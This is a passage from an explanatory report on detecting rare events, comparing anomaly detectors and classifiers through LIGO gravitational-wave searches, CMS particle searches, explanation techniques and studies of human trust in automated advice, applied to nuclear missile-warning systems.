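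$$\hat\rho=\frac{\rho}{\left[\left(1+(\chi_r^2)^3\right)/2\right]^{1/6}}$$

If a glitch has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and a $\chi_r^2$ of 4, its reweighted ratio is 5.6. An ordinary two-class classifier has no such check for observations that differ from its training data.

A burst search uses no templates. The main one, coherent WaveBurst, looks for moments when both detectors record more energy than usual, and reconstructs the single wave that best explains both recordings. Its score is

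$$\eta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2E_c}{1+E_n/E_c}}$$

where $E_c$ is the energy that the two recordings have in common and $E_n$ is the energy left over after the software subtracts the reconstructed wave. Like an anomaly detector, a burst search can find a signal that nobody predicted. But it does make one strong assumption, that a real wave reaches both sites almost together and looks much the same at each. A lorry driving past one detector may be just as unusual, but it would get a low score.

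### The first detection

On 14 September 2015, coherent WaveBurst flagged a signal, now called GW150914, within three minutes. A second burst search found it independently a few hours later (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions*). The template search then found the same signal in data collected up to 20 October, which included 16 days when both detectors were working.

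The burst search had a head start because the template programs needed more than about a week of stable operation to estimate reliably how significant an event was (*Weak in the Presence of Beauty*, 2026). Templates aren't inherently slow, and several template programs now analyse data live.

Both searches found that noise would very rarely produce such a strong event:

| Search | Background generated | False-alarm rate at the strength of GW150914 |
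|---|---|---|
| About 250,000 templates | 608,000 years | Less than 1 in 203,000 years |
| Burst search, for signals that rise in frequency | 67,400 years | Less than 1 in 22,500 years |
| Burst search, for signals of any shape except known glitches | 67,400 years | 1 in 8,400 years |

The first two rates are only upper limits, because in both searches no noise event in the relevant class was as strong as the signal. The physicists could say only that the rate was below one event in the whole background, and they divided that background by three because each search sorted events into three classes. The template search seems better by a factor of nine mostly because the physicists generated more background for it.

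The third row gives a measured rate. When two black holes spiral together, the frequency of their gravitational wave rises, and the burst search normally puts events with this pattern in a separate class. Without that class, four noise events scored higher than GW150914. In each of them, two glitches in one detector coincided by chance with one in the other.

The burst search also puts events that look like known glitches in a separate class, so that they don't raise the background for other events. Missile-warning engineers could similarly set one threshold for tracks that resemble known sensor faults and another for tracks that climb and speed up as rockets do, without specifying which missile they expect.

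### Thousands of years of background from 16 days

The physicists generated these long backgrounds by shifting the time stamps of one detector. If they add ten seconds to every time stamp from Louisiana and search again, any coincidence they find is almost certainly chance, because no gravitational wave takes ten seconds to travel between the sites. Each shift provides up to another 16 days of background, and about 1.6 million shifts provided the burst search's 67,400 years.

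The method works because it reuses each glitch many times. If each detector recorded 1,000 glitches in 16 days (an invented figure), there would be a million ways to pair them, and the unshifted data would contain very few of those pairs. However, shifting cannot reveal a kind of glitch that did not occur during the 16 days.

Abbott and colleagues point out that it also can't show how often one cause disturbs both detectors. To rule out a shared disturbance for GW150914, the physicists had to use the seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors that record each site's surroundings. Abbott and colleagues report that the disturbances these sensors recorded in the second around the signal could explain at most 6 per cent of its amplitude.

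If a missile-warning alarm requires two sensors to agree and their errors are independent, time-shifting could make the 3,000-year test far shorter. No published study appears to have tested this for warning sensors, so the following is inferred from how the sensors work.

An infrared satellite and a ground radar probably meet the condition for most natural noise, because they rely on different physics. Engineers would have to shift the data by much longer than a glint lasts, and preferably by whole days, because false alarms may depend on the time of day. If both sensors raised all their false alarms during the same tenth of the day, the false alarms would actually coincide ten times as often as estimated from shifts of random length.

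The engineers would also have to allow more time between the two detections. LIGO's template search accepts pairs of detections up to 15 milliseconds apart, but a radar may detect a missile minutes after a satellite does. A ten-minute window is 40,000 times as long, and the number of chance coincidences grows in proportion. Requiring the positions measured by the two sensors to match would eliminate many of these coincidences.

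Two satellites of the same design are less likely to meet the condition, because they may share a software fault or react to the same clouds. The condition also fails if both sensors' reports pass through one computer. Time-shifted sensor data would not have revealed the exercise data on NORAD's screens in 1979 or the faulty chip in 1980.

The method's estimate also leaves out harmless rockets that someone mistakes for an attack. Both sensors detect a satellite launch at the same time, but shifting the data separates the two detections.

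### Machine-learning searches for gravitational waves

Newer searches learn some of their rules from data. *GWAK* (2023) describes an anomaly search for gravitational waves that uses neural networks. It looks for properties that many kinds of gravitational waves share, such as oscillation and correlation between detectors, so it doesn't need an exact waveform.

Inguglia, Haigh and colleagues (2026), in *MADGRAV*, went further by using simulated signals to train an anomaly detector. They first trained an autoencoder to rebuild real LIGO noise, using about 36 hours of data from each detector. They then gave it pairs of examples, each consisting of one second of noise and the same second with a simulated black-hole merger added. The training penalty was

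$$L=L_{\text{noise}}+2\max\bigl(0,\;3L_{\text{noise}}-L_{\text{signal}}\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{noise}}$ and $L_{\text{signal}}$ are the average errors in rebuilding the two kinds of example. The second term disappears once the network rebuilds signals at least three times as badly as noise. This addresses a known weakness of autoencoders, which sometimes rebuild anomalies well, but it does so only for signals similar to the simulated ones.

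After further stages that rejected glitches and compared the two detectors, the search made 47 detections in 443 days of data, each with a false-alarm rate below one a year. Coherent WaveBurst had already found 44 of them. Among fairly strong signals in the official catalogues, MADGRAV's success depended on the mass of the black holes or neutron stars that produced them:

| Total mass, in Suns | Share of catalogued signals found |
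|---|---|
| Below 30 | 8% |
| 30 to 100 | 40% |
| Above 100 | 53% |

Heavy pairs produce short bursts that fit into the network's one-second windows. Light pairs take longer to spiral together, so each window probably contains too little of the signal for it to stand out. Even at the highest masses, the search missed almost half of the signals. The catalogues contain only signals that other searches found, so the percentages do not show how well MADGRAV would find a kind of signal that all of those searches miss.

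In *GW-FALCON*, Papigkiotis, Vardakas and Stergioulas (2026) trained small neural networks as classifiers to tell signal from noise. They used only simulated data because the planned detectors, the Einstein Telescope and Cosmic Explorer, do not exist yet. They simulated mergers involving neutron stars and added simulated noise for each detector. The networks could raise an alarm tens to hundreds of seconds before the merger. Their accuracy was about 90 per cent for the Einstein Telescope and above 97 per cent for Cosmic Explorer.

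However, the simulated noise was Gaussian and contained no glitches, so the test left out the events most likely to cause false alarms. The false-alarm probability for the Einstein Telescope was up to a few per cent. At 1 per cent, a network that scored one stretch of data every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

Classifiers have also done well on real noise. Papigkiotis and colleagues report that a classifier called AresGW was the first to outperform a standard template search, though not a fully optimised one, for black holes of 7 to 50 solar masses. A later version trained on real LIGO data found eight new signals, each judged at least as likely as not to be real. Its builders had real background data and a reliable theory of the signal. Missile-warning engineers have both for plumes, but they have only the background data for launch patterns.

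### Learning the background beside a possible signal

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together, and physicists search the debris for new particles. A heavy new particle might decay into two jets, which are narrow sprays of ordinary particles. Physicists can use the energy and direction of the jets to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. In ordinary collisions, the number of jet pairs falls smoothly as this mass increases, so a new particle would add a bump at its own mass.

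This lets physicists learn the background from the data on either side of a possible bump. In a method called classification without labels, they train a classifier to distinguish events in a chosen range of masses from events in the neighbouring ranges. Suppose that a share $f$ of the events in the chosen range come from a new particle, and that the neighbouring ranges contain only background. An ideal classifier then learns the ratio

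$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{chosen range})}{p(x\mid\text{neighbouring ranges})}=1-f+f\,\frac{p(x\mid\text{signal})}{p(x\mid\text{background})}$$

This ratio rises whenever the likelihood ratio on the right rises, so the classifier ranks events in the best possible order even though nobody has labelled them. The features $x$ must describe the inside of the jets and have the same background distribution in every range. If there is no new particle, $f$ is zero and the ratio is 1 for every event, so the classifier learns only random fluctuations.

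When there is a new particle, the method often works well even if signal events make up only about 1 per cent of the total or less, according to *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). CMS is one of the LHC's large detectors.

Engineers could not use the method to prepare for a first nuclear attack, because the data must already contain many examples of the signal. It might help them find a new kind of false track that occurs mostly in one region, by comparing that region with its neighbours.

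Physicists tested many such methods in the LHC Olympics 2020, a challenge in which teams searched simulated collisions without knowing what the organisers had hidden in them. Some teams identified the new particle in the first set of data. The second set contained no new particle. Nobody found the particle in the third set. It decayed in two different ways, so a search for either kind of decay covered only part of the signal.

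### The CMS search for unknown particles

The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, applied five methods to real collisions from 2016 to 2018:

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| VAE-QR | Real jets that are almost all background |
| CWoLa Hunting | Real events inside and beside a range of masses |
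| Tag N' Train | The same, with an autoencoder that scores one jet to help sort the other |
| CATHODE | Real events inside the range, and artificial background modelled on events outside it |
| QUAK | Simulated background and several kinds of simulated signal |

VAE-QR uses an autoencoder, which rated high-mass events as anomalous because they are rare, even when nothing else about them was odd. The physicists corrected for this by setting separate thresholds so that the same share of events passed at every mass. A launch-pattern detector could similarly have a separate threshold for rarely used launch sites, although engineers would have few launches to set it from.

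None of the methods found convincing evidence of a new particle. The largest excess, from a variant of CATHODE, was 2.9 standard deviations above the expected background, and particle physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. Because the search used several methods and covered many possible masses, an excess of this size can easily occur by chance.

The physicists also added simulated signals of known kinds to the data to measure how well each method would have found them. They varied the number of prongs, or separate cores, in each jet. A simple selection for two-pronged jets helped to find a two-pronged signal but was worse than no selection for a three-pronged one. The selection for three-pronged jets was also worse than no selection for the two-pronged signal. All the anomaly methods improved the search for both signals.

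A version of QUAK trained only on the signal in question was more sensitive than any of the general methods. It is less clear how much sensitivity the general methods lose. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, calls the loss modest, but the CMS Collaboration reports that an earlier search dedicated to one of the signals set significantly tighter limits on it.

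The anomaly methods did not always help. The next table compares the best of them with a search that ignored the jets' internal structure. A factor of 2 means the anomaly method could rule out a signal half as strong as the other search could, and a factor below 1 means it did worse. The figures are for a new particle with a mass of 3 TeV, about 3,000 times that of a proton, and the ranges cover different masses of the particles it decays into.

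| Prongs in the two jets | Improvement factor |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 7.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Ordinary jets have one prong, so in the bottom row one of the two jets looks like background. Some two-pronged signals were also hard to find because their prongs were so close together that they looked like one. In missile warning, an attack in which only some launches look unusual could be hard to detect for the same reason. No method was best for every signal, which is consistent with the limits on general tests.

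In a small test of unseen types, the physicists removed one kind of signal from QUAK's training data, and its sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30 per cent. This drop was much smaller than that of many of the intrusion classifiers on unseen attacks, perhaps because the remaining simulated signals resembled the missing one. A launch pattern unlike any simulated scenario could be much harder to detect.

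To check that such methods work on real data, the physicists treated a known particle, the top quark, as if it were undiscovered. The classifier picked out a clear top-quark signal without using labels, and the jets it selected had the right mass and number of prongs. Both the test and the search relied on a large number of similar events, whereas a warning officer might have only one launch pattern to judge.

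### How many labelled anomalies a classifier needs

Astronomers expect the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to discover more than 5 million objects in the Solar System during a ten-year survey. They want to find the unusual ones, including kinds that nobody has imagined. *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System* (Rogers, Lintott and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of the survey to compare anomaly detection with a classifier trained on labelled anomalies.

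They described each object by three features of its orbit and two of its colour, and fitted a mixture of 71 Gaussians to these data. They used the mixture to generate three kinds of artificial anomalies, much as Han and colleagues had done, and then tested nine methods that use no labels. The measure here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies detected and the share of normal objects correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

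| Kind of anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Global: can lie far from all normal objects | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Clustered: form groups of their own | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Local: lie at the edge of a normal group | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The nearest-neighbour method was the best of the nine for global anomalies but no better than guessing for clustered ones. Anomalies that lie close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated.

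For global anomalies, Rogers and colleagues also trained a classifier, XGBoost, on increasing numbers of labelled examples. It needed 57 to reach 95 per cent of the nearest-neighbour method's balanced accuracy, and 40 to reach 95 per cent of its F1 score. It would presumably need somewhat more to beat that method. Wheat and colleagues found a similar number for industrial faults, where labels began to help at 30 to 50 examples.

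In both studies, the labelled anomalies came from the same distribution as the test anomalies. Rogers and colleagues note that a classifier needs examples of every type of anomaly it is supposed to find. They suggest that astronomers look through the objects with the highest anomaly scores, label the interesting ones and train a classifier on those labels. Missile-warning engineers could collect examples of sensor faults and odd launches this way and use them as non-attack data, but they could not collect examples of attacks.

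### Time, mistakes and adversaries

Physicists have time to check a detection. The burst search flagged GW150914 within minutes, but the physicists waited two days to tell other astronomers where to look and five months to publish the discovery. They also estimated its significance using data recorded for weeks after the event. In an attack with intercontinental missiles, leaders would have about 15 minutes to respond, so engineers would have to finish all such calculations in advance.

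A false alarm also does much less harm in physics. In 2024, CMS used two anomaly detectors to help decide, within a few microseconds, which collisions to keep. The detectors had learned from real collisions, without any simulated signals. Vami reports that they selected more than four billion events for storage. Storing an ordinary event wastes some disk space, and an unexplained event might lead to a discovery. In missile warning, an unexplained event may be the most dangerous kind, because officers have no time to investigate it.

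LIGO and its partners have confidently detected more than 200 gravitational-wave signals, and more keep arriving, so physicists can find out which signals a search misses and improve it. But a missile-warning system may have to detect the first attack without having observed a real one before.

Finally, an adversary, unlike a black hole, might change its behaviour in response to a new search method. It could imitate routine launches. It could also interfere with a satellite and a radar at the same moment, in which case their errors would no longer be independent and a false-alarm rate calculated from time-shifted peacetime data would be far too low.

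## What each method can tell a warning officer

A warning officer has a few minutes to judge whether a report is valid, whereas physicists can spend months on a signal they don't understand. The information a detector displays with its alarm therefore matters.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command that divides missile warning into three roles. In detection, crews and their systems pick out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background such as auroras, solar glare and known satellites. In discrimination, they separate events that threaten US interests from those that don't. In notification, they tell command centres who launched what, when and where. Each role involves a trade-off between performance and mistaken reports, and according to the instruction, crews can adjust the balance but never eliminate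 the mistakes.

The right balance depends on who receives the warning. Commanders in a war zone want reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones, because a short-range missile leaves little time to react. Strategic warning, which could lead to a decision about nuclear weapons, has to be unambiguous.

During a Soviet exercise in March 1980, one missile seemed able to reach Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1980), reports that officers ended their threat assessment conference after five minutes, when they knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The officers needed a better estimate of the point of impact, not a verdict on whether the launch looked like an attack.

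### Two messages about one track

Suppose sensors detect a missile rising from a part of the North Pacific from which the archive records no launches. An anomaly detector might display "unlike past data, mainly in launch position and heading". An attack classifier might display "resembles simulated scenario 12, a submarine strike on warning radars, score 0.97".

The first message points to two measurements, so the officer can compare the position with another sensor's and look for an announced test in the area. But the message doesn't give a cause. The same words could result from a navy testing a missile from a new patrol area, a research rocket fired from a ship, an error in the satellite's pointing or a real attack, and the officer has to think of these possibilities under pressure.

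The second message does give a possible cause, which the officer can use to predict what should happen next. If every version of scenario 12 has more missiles following within two minutes, and none appear, the officer has a reason to doubt the match. However, the classifier can name only scenarios that its builders wrote, so if the real event is not among them, it may name the closest wrong one.

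As in the earlier two-class example, the classifier can be very confident about a track unlike anything in its training data. Suppose it chooses among three equally common scenarios, each a round cluster of examples on two features (the figures are again invented). A new track lies 6 standard deviations from the centre of the first cluster, 7 from the second and 8 from the third. The classifier gives the first scenario a probability of

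$$\frac{e^{-6^2/2}}{e^{-6^2/2}+e^{-7^2/2}+e^{-8^2/2}}\approx 0.998$$

Yet only about 1 in 66 million examples of that scenario lie so far from its centre. The 0.998 means that the first scenario fits better than the other two, but an officer could easily think it means that the scenario fits well. The Purdue reactor classifier made a similar mistake when it labelled every case in an unfamiliar test as false data.

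### Which features raised the score

Software has to divide the anomaly score among the features, a step called feature attribution, to produce the words "mainly in launch position and heading". Suppose the North Pacific track has four unrelated features. Its launch position is 4 standard deviations from the average, its heading 3, and its burn time and brightness half a standard deviation each. The squared distance is 16 + 9 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 25.5, so position contributes 63 per cent of the score and heading 35 per cent.

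Attribution is less helpful when features are related. Take the earlier track with a burn 1.5 standard deviations above average and a speed 1.5 below, which had a squared distance of 45. The natural way to divide that score gives each feature

$$x_i\,(\Sigma^{-1}x)_i=\frac{1.5\times(1.5+0.9\times1.5)}{0.19}=22.5$$

or exactly half. An officer who then looked up the burn time and the speed would find nothing remarkable about either, and might dismiss the alarm. The strange thing about the track is the combination, which a list of features doesn't show.

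Layer-wise relevance propagation is a common technique for neural networks. It starts with the network's score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, used a technique of this kind to check whether anomaly detectors raise alarms for the right reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to unintended gestures by the people around it. The researchers trained three detectors on photographs of flawless products, then tested them on photographs with defects. They compared the pixels that had raised each score with the pixels where the defect was. These are some of the worst mismatches:

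| Detector | Product | AUC | Match between explanation and defect (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | Wood | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Deep one-class network | Toothbrush | 0.96 | 0.20 |

All three detectors would pass an ordinary test. But in one picture of wood, the density detector's score came mainly from the grain and hardly at all from the small holes that were the defect. In a picture of a dirty bottle, the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the rim, while the dirt was in the middle.

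A poor match could also mean that the explanation technique misrepresented the detector. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute poor matches mainly to how the detectors work. An autoencoder, for example, may reconstruct a large stain more easily than the harmless fine detail around it. They found that combining several kinds of detector reduced the problem, because the detectors have different weaknesses.

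A later experiment produced stronger evidence because it tested a prediction made from the explanations. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a detector that scores a product photograph by its distance from similar training photographs. Attribution showed that part of the score came from irrelevant fine detail in the background, so removing that detail should lower the scores. When the researchers switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that smooths fine detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though image quality had improved.

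Missile-warning engineers could cause the same failure by installing ground software that removes more noise. All the anomaly scores might fall, and crews would probably notice only fewer false alarms, which looks like progress. Engineers might foresee the problem if they examined the attributions for recorded test launches beforehand.

Classifiers have the same weakness. In another experiment in the 2024 paper, a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an overall accuracy of 89 per cent, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on images from one of its two sources, but on images from the other it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients without the disease. The network that supplied its features represented X-rays as similar partly because they had similar text printed on them. An attack classifier that had learned its simulator's quirks would make the same kind of error,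 and attribution might reveal it if the quirk were in a part of the image where no missile could be.

### Similar events from the past

Software can also show the officer the recorded events that most resemble the new one. For the North Pacific track, these might be three submarine tests from other parts of the ocean. People can take in such a comparison quickly and look up how each earlier event ended.

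An anomaly detector's archive contains only peacetime data, so every event in it ended harmlessly. A new event's nearest neighbours will therefore be harmless whatever the new event is, which makes them poor evidence that it is harmless too. A classifier's nearest examples may be simulated attacks, but these are equally poor evidence of a real attack, since someone wrote them as attacks.

The search also always returns a nearest event, which may be nothing like the new one, so the officer needs to know how far away it is and whether that distance is unusual. This comparison becomes less informative when there are many features. With two unrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two ordinary events is usually between 0.3 and 3.8. With 100 such features, it is usually between 12 and 16, so the most similar event in the archive is not much closer than a typical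 one.

### The smallest change that would make an event normal

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change about an event for the detector to score it as normal. With four features and one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the detector's threshold is a squared distance of about 18.5, and the North Pacific track scores 25.5. The detector would have scored the track as normal if its launch position had been 3 standard deviations from the average instead of 4, or if its heading had been 1.4 instead of 3.

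For the track with the long burn and low speed, the counterfactual is more useful than the attribution. It shows that the track would have passed with the same burn if its final speed had been about average. From this, the officer can see that the rocket was too slow for how long it burned, which might mean a heavy payload, a failing motor or a bad measurement.

Images have too many pixels for such simple sums. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, trained a second neural network to alter anomalous images. If $\phi$ is the detector's score, the network looks for a new image $\bar{x}$ near the original $x$ such that

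$$\phi(\bar{x})\approx 0\quad\text{and}\quad\|\bar{x}-x\|_1\le\epsilon$$

The first condition requires the detector to rate the new image as normal, and the second limits how much the pixels change in total. Further penalties keep the image realistic and make the network produce several different alterations of each anomaly.

In one test, the normal images were red handwritten digits and the digit one in any colour. A green seven was an anomaly because it was neither red nor a one. A heatmap, an attribution drawn over the image, highlighted the seven's horizontal bar but did not show that the colour was wrong. The counterfactuals included both corrections, a green digit one and a red seven.

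The researchers then trained a classifier on the same normal digits and on anomalies that were all blue. Its AUC was 0.75 on anomalies of every colour, while a detector trained with handwritten letters in many colours as artificial anomalies scored 0.98. The classifier's counterfactuals helped to explain the gap. They looked roughly like normal digits for a blue zero, but not for a yellow eight or a cyan five. The classifier had learned to associate anomalies with the colour blue, much as an attack classifier might learn to associate attacks with the salvos in its simulations.

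This result doesn't favour training on normal data alone, because the better detector also learned from artificial anomalies. Deep SVDD, the only method in the study trained solely on normal images, produced the worst counterfactuals, some of which merely reproduced the anomaly. It was also a poor detector, with an average AUC of 0.77 on the coloured digits, and Liznerski and colleagues suggest that this is why its explanations were poor. An explanation can accurately reflect how a bad detector works and still be useless for understanding the event.

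Counterfactuals are probably more useful to engineers than to officers. Engineers could give a classifier data on five missiles launched from a silo field, then vary the number of missiles and the launch site separately to see which one changes the verdict. A counterfactual shows an officer where the detector's boundary lies, such as a heading on which it would have classed the missile as normal, but the officer still has to assess the missile on its actual heading.

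### Alarms that are usually false

The experiments described below examine how people use such displays, but none tested nuclear warning crews. In the closest one, Ray, Conlon and colleagues tested an infrared-satellite classifier with Space Force satellite operators.

Much of the other evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners said that most alarms are false and that people have to check them by hand. Many of these alarms were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was designed to find but the behaviour is legitimate, such as an administrator running an unusual program. In missile warning, a test launch is a benign trigger. Better sensors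 can't remove such alarms, so the analysts wanted alarms to come with enough explanation and context to be dismissed quickly. The study did not measure how accurately practitioners judged alarms.

In a 1995 laboratory experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues had students work on a task while alarms went off. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were genuine, and about nine in ten students responded to roughly that share of them. A warning crew can't ignore alarms in this way, because its procedures require a response to each one, but its members might check less carefully after a long run of false alarms.

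The other effect is that people who have to find targets for themselves miss more of them when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. Nuclear attacks are far rarer than that. A large salvo would not be hidden in clutter, so the finding applies more to a single dim track that software has scored just below its threshold. Drills make targets more common and may counteract the effect, though mainly for attacks that resemble the drills.

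In a small field study, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) had 12 security centre staff judge real alarms. The staff were right in 83 per cent of their decisions but rarely gave a correct justification. People can also be right for the wrong reasons. An officer who has dismissed a hundred glints on a mistaken theory of glints may misjudge the first alarm with another cause. A detector that displayed its reasons would at least give the officer something to compare that theory with.

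### Advice from a machine

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both mistakes have cost lives. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to the system misidentifying aircraft and partly to crews habitually relying on automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

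Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

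People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers read this as a sign that a little knowledge produces overconfidence in AI. But the advice could be right, so a change of answer was not always a mistake.

The 2026 study separated the two. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in those rounds, including those with good advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 per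 cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials is about what you would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already correct.

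The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the public. One would want a warning officer to respond as the cadets did, but that depends on someone having tested the adviser. Anyone describing an attack detector honestly would have to say that its false-alarm rate comes from real recordings and its detection rate only from simulations.

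Cadets aren't experienced officers, and the two surveys were three years apart. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who relied on a detector that stayed silent during a real attack would make this kind of error.

One experiment did use nuclear warnings. In an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao presented 113 people with five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but an AI system estimated the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

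| Experience with the AI system | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| It had been reliable in four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| It had clearly failed in one of them | 9.1% |
| No AI system | 8.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34, so the result depends on few decisions. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received human advice, which might have been just as persuasive. Still, the middle row suggests that crews could take an inexpensive precaution by training with a detector that is sometimes badly wrong, so that a good peacetime record doesn't lead them to stop checking.

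### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) warns that operators may have too little time or information to challenge an AI system's mistake. Explanations give the officer more information but take time to read.

Explanations can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published experiments in which people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law-school test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Adding explanations to the AI's advice didn't improve results further, because people became more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Participants had far more time than a warning officer would, so officers may do worse.

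More context doesn't always help software either. In a test without human participants, Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, had a program rank security alerts to try to put real attacks near the top. They gave it first the alerts alone, then the chain of events around each alert, and finally predictions of what might follow. The chain of events helped considerably. In one dataset, predictions covering the next 40 minutes improved the average rank of real attacks from 22 to 8.5, but the benefit varied with how far ahead the predictions reached.

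Short explanations that lead to a check are therefore the most likely to help a warning officer. If the explanation is "unusual heading", the officer can compare the heading with data from a second sensor or a launch notice. "Resembles scenario 12" is useful if the message also includes what else should be visible by now in that scenario. The officer can't check an explanation that only describes the inside of the network, so it can do little except make the alarm more or less convincing.

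### What a confidence score could mean

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats. The software should combine satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports to produce "confidence-scored alerts", according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The alerts should be usable whether an analyst makes each decision, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated.

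A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the alerts are right. Of all alerts with a score of 0.97, 97 per cent should be correct. Whether anyone can check this depends on what the score is about:

| What the score of 0.97 refers to | What it means if accurate | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The track comes from a rocket | 97% of tracks with this score come from rockets | Compare with recorded launches |
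| The event is unusual | It is more unusual than 97% of peacetime events | Compare with peacetime data kept out of training |
| The pattern resembles a simulated attack | 97% of test cases with this score are simulated attacks | Compare with simulations, for the mix of cases they chose |
| An attack is under way | 97% of events with this score are attacks | They can't, because no attack has occurred |

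An officer who sees only "0.97" can't tell which kind of score it is, although the kinds call for very different responses. At 8,000 infrared events a year, 240 would be more unusual than 97 per cent of peacetime events, so a score of that kind is routine. Someone has to correct the third score for how rare attacks are before it can be used as a probability of attack.

Peacetime experience can still prove a score wrong. Suppose software twice reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence, and both reports are false. If the score were calibrated and the errors independent, the chance of that would be 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 1,100, so two false alarms are enough to discredit the score. But nobody can learn from years without a high score how reliable one would be.

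The request covers missile defence in general, and conventional wars provide real attacks to check scores against. Software could prove accurate on barrages like those Iran has fired, and crews would then have reason to trust its scores for such attacks. If a display used the same number for a possible nuclear attack, crews would be inclined to trust that too, although it had not been checked against real nuclear attacks. The Defense Innovation Unit could prevent this by requiring each alert to state what the score refers to and which data support it, for example "97 per cent likely to be a rocket, based on recorded launches". An automated system acting on the number would need this information even more than an officer would, because it has no other way to detect that the score refers to something different.

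## Running the two methods together

An attack classifier can miss attacks its builders didn't simulate, and an anomaly detector raises alarms for harmless but unusual events. Engineers could run both and hope that each corrects the other's errors. How well this works depends on how the engineers combine the outputs and how often the two models make the same mistake.

### Requiring one alarm or two

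In the two-feature example of an unseen attack, the classifier detected 82 per cent of the simulated attacks and the anomaly detector 66 per cent, each with one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Assume for now that their errors are independent. If an alarm from either model is enough, an attack goes undetected only when both miss it, so the detection rate is

$$1-(1-0.82)(1-0.66)\approx 0.94$$

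If both models have to raise an alarm, the detection rate is 0.82 × 0.66, or 54 per cent. Accepting an alarm from either model roughly doubles the false alarms, to 2 per 1,000, while requiring both reduces them to one in a million.

The classifier raises an alarm for only 0.1 per cent of attacks of the unseen type. The "either" rule detects 66 per cent of them, almost all through the anomaly detector. The "both" rule detects almost none, because it also needs an alarm from the classifier, which misses nearly every attack that its builders did not anticipate.

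The errors in this example are not really independent, because both models use the number of missiles. An exact calculation gives different results:

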